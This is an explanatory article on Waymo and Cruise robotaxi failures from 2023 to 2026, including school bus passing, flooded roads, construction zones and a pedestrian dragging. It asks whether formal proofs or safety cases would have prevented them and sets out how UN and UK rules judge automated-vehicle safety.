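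In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove past it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The software had a feature meant to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, it sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus and moved the car out of the way.

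The car had detected the bus, so this was a failure to give one rule priority over another. A specification could have required the car to remain stopped in the next frame whenever it was stopped for a bus with active signals:

□ ( stopped for bus ∧ signals active → ○ stopped )

If engineers had proved this for every output the prediction software could produce, the new prediction method could not have broken it. Years of good driving before August 2025 did not provide that protection, because the older software had not behaved this way.

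Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault but no collisions, so the fault didn't show up in its crash comparison. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the agency to open an investigation in October 2025. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, Austin's school district reported 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure it about software updates.

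Another incident in Austin, on 12 January 2026, had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. It sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

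A proof about the planner would not have prevented this if the proof assumed that the remote assistant's answers were correct. Engineers could instead treat the assistant as another sensor that can be wrong, and require the car to wait until it has independent evidence that the signals are off. The car would then sometimes wait behind a parked bus for no reason, but that is a much smaller problem than driving past children crossing the road.

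### Flooded roads and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the car drove into the water in San Antonio and the flood swept it away, injuring no one. Unlike the camera software in the earlier example of a flooded dip, the car's software detected water that might be too deep. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car slowed down and kept going.

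A suitable specification would require the car to stop before any water that might be too deep. The software had already perceived the warning it needed, so a proof about its decisions could have covered this case. The proof would still have depended on the assumption that the software detects deep water early enough for the car to stop.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim measure, narrowed the conditions in which they may drive, known as the operational design domain (ODD), through weather-related restrictions and map changes. Floods on faster roads are now more likely to be outside the ODD, but avoiding them depends on predicting where they will occur. This is a reasonable precaution, though it may not keep vehicles away from a street flooded by a burst water main on a dry day.

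Waymo's cars have also mishandled roadworks. In April 2026, Waymo reviewed six events in Phoenix in which its cars had failed to recognise signs closing a freeway ramp and had driven past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the fault to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

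A proof about priorities would address only the first of these causes. A proof that covered the other would have to assume that the software recognises every closed lane, which is hard to support because construction crews arrange signs and cones in many ways. A list of planned closures would help, and Waymo's remedy included changes to better identify planned construction zones, but the list can't include a lane that a crew closed ten minutes ago.

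The seven events on one day also show a weakness in the mileage calculation, which assumes that crashes happen independently. Every car in a fleet may run the same software, so an unfamiliar arrangement of cones can mislead many of them within a few hours. A fleet can drive many miles without trouble and then have several similar failures at once.

### Police tape and a person under the car

Ian Horrocks cited an incident in which a car drove into a taped-off crime scene in London. The incident is poor evidence about automated driving, because Waymo told LBC that a human was driving the car in manual mode. Waymo also said the car would have identified the danger and stopped if it had been driving itself, but the incident didn't test that claim.

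LBC mentions two American cases that are more relevant. A driverless Waymo ended up at a crime scene in Atlanta where two police officers had been shot, and another drove a passenger through a police standoff in Los Angeles in December 2025. For taped-off areas, engineers could require the car never to cross police tape and assume that its sensors always detect the tape. A standoff may have no tape, only officers crouching behind their cars. Engineers would then have to specify which arrangements of people and vehicles mean that a street is closed, which is about as difficult as defining a pedestrian in pixels.

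The Cruise crash in San Francisco in October 2023 raises a different problem. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi's software mistook the impact for a side collision, and the robotaxi then tried to pull over while she was underneath it, dragging her about six metres.

A proof that the car never causes a collision doesn't cover what the car should do after a collision somebody else caused. Engineers would need a separate requirement, for example that the car stay still after an impact until it has evidence that nobody is under or touching it. The perceived scene would also have to include the space under the car, which most sensors can't see. If the software treats unseen space as empty, it may judge the requirement met and move the car while someone is under it.

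### What regulators accept as evidence

Regulators increasingly ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an automated car is safe enough for a particular use. The evidence can include proofs, simulations, track tests and road data, but regulators don't generally require a mathematical proof that the car is safe.

The clearest international example is a UN regulation on automated driving. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved it on 24 June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system and show that the car poses no unreasonable risk. They must also show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible.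 After release, they must monitor how the cars perform and report the results.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) quotes the session reports, in which a co-chair of the working group explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on fixed tests with a pass mark. Manufacturers can therefore use formal verification where it suits them, but assessors have to judge whether a proof's assumptions are realistic, which requires more expertise than reading a test result.

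The regulation can't take effect before the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote. Under the notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July 2026, countries have six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect when that period ends, but countries that object don't have to apply it.

The UN regulation requires a car to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, authorised cars should similarly be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. *Driverless cars in London* (Lewis, 2026) also identifies legal liability and the handover to a human driver as key questions for the UK framework. Neither the UN nor the UK standard is a formal specification. For example, a competent driver slows down near a school, but someone has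 to decide by how much before a model checker can test whether the car does the same.

Waymo's published comparison doesn't directly answer this question either, because its baseline is the average of all drivers, including careless ones. In other research, the company compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. That model is closer to the legal standard, but the research covers responses to particular conflicts rather than crash rates over millions of miles. Waymo says its crash comparison doesn't establish whether a car is safe enough, and that it decides this before each release using its safety framework and safety case.

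Technical standards take a similar approach. UL 4600 covers the safety case for a whole autonomous product, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles. Ghalan and colleagues point out that such standards call for engineers to list the ways a system can fail, which is especially difficult for end-to-end networks.

In a safety case, a proof can support a claim about the car's decisions, but the manufacturer still needs separate evidence about perception. The monitoring that the UN regulation requires could provide some of that evidence if companies recorded failed assumptions as well as crashes.
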